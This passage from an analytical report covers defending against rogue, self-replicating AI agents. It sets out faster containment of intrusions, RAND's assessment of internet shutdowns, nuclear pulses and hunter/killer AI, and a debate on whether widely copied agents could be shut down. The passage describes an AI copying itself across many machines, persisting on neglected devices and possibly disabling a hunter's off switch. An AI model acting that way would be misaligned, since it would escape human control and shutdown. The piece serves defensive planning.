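MalwareTech argues that companies are buying AI to interpret alarms faster when they should be speeding up containment. According to figures it cites from the security firm CrowdStrike, criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to another machine or a more powerful account. If containment takes 30 minutes after an alarm, even a system that interprets the alarm instantly is too slow to stop the average intruder from spreading. In many organisations, reviewing the incident and agreeing on a response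 takes days.

Some alarms, such as those for attempts to steal stored passwords, are rarely false. MalwareTech recommends automatically isolating the machine and locking the user's account as soon as one of these alarms goes off, which ordinary security software can do without a language model. Defenders can reconnect the machine later if the alarm was false.

The 29-minute average is also shorter than the 54-minute hops in Palisade's four-server chain. A company that can contain an ordinary skilled intruder in time could probably contain an agent that moves as slowly as Palisade's, if it can recognise the agent. Defensive AI might be more useful for deciding what to repair, testing the repair and checking that nothing remains, since these steps now take longest.

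MalwareTech also considers the defender's job harder than the attacker's. An attacking agent can usually tell at once whether a step worked, while a defending agent has to combine many uncertain signals and avoid disrupting legitimate work. This argument is strongest for defending agents that chase an intruder through a network, and weaker for routine tasks such as changing passwords or rebuilding machines, where success is easy to check.

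### RAND's study of last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do alone, quickly and worldwide if an AI threatened the survival of government or humanity. This scenario is far more extreme than the outbreaks estimated earlier. Vermeer considered shutting down the internet, detonating nuclear weapons in space and releasing specialised AI tools, and concluded that none of these options was likely to be reliable.

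An internet shutdown could target the system that tells networks how to reach one another, but this would probably require control of most of the largest network companies, many of which are outside the United States. It could also target DNS, which translates names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 DNS root servers, and nine of those organisations are based in the United States, so targeting DNS looks more practical. But other computers store copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for up to a day. An AI could also save the numerical addresses it needed and connect without DNS.

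Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. It has more than 1,000 exchange points linking its networks and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points and important groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain. All these methods would slow or contain an AI without removing it, and they would disrupt the communications needed to coordinate the cleanup.

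A nuclear explosion at high altitude creates an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that strong coverage of the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and coverage of a tenth of the world's land about 150. Buildings would shield many computers, perhaps including those in the data centres that mattered most. The pulses could cripple power grids, and other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

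Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools are somewhat more promising, though highly speculative. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would search for the rogue AI and delete it. Both would need strong hacking skills and, like Welchia, would spread to other people's machines. A built-in off switch would make them safer, but the rogue AI might find it and use it. Limits on a hunter could also make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI, although access to whole data centres might make up for this.

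These doubts don't extend to local steps, such as dividing networks or cutting power to particular data centres, which Vermeer deliberately excluded. His strongest practical recommendation is to plan with other countries and companies before a crisis, which he notes would make more options available. In a separate RAND exercise, *Infinite Potential*, participants acted as senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They needed to establish who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response.

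### Whether anyone could shut down a widely copied agent

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, believes the world is quickly nearing a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, expects real networks to be much harder to spread through. *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* (Landymore) quotes both from interviews with *The Guardian*. O'Reilly compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and said that even moderate monitoring could make the results look far less alarming. Like the experts who spoke to Live Science, he also expects large transfers to expose an agent.

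Ladish and O'Reilly are partly describing different settings. O'Reilly's argument is convincing for a large model in a company that watches its network and acts on alarms. It has little bearing on the homes and neglected servers where Conficker and Mozi survived. It also becomes less convincing as models small enough to run on household devices improve.

Ladish would be right about a growing population of agents only if copies found new machines faster than owners, providers and police removed them. If data centre operators cooperated, they might remove thousands of copies from a few sites in an afternoon, but a few hundred copies spread across badly maintained networks in many countries could last for years.

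Complete eradication looks unlikely for an agent that can run on cheap devices, but the surviving copies may have little computing power. Based on Anthropic's figures for Kimwolf, a remnant of 12,500 television boxes, the size of Mozi, would have about a quarter of the computing power of one H100 graphics processor. That is enough to run roughly 800 slow copies of a small model, which could still do harm, especially if a newly discovered flaw let them spread again.

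Even complete eradication might be temporary. Anyone who kept the harness and a copy of an open-weight model could release the agent again, and it would return to any machine whose owner had removed it but hadn't fixed the weakness that let it in.
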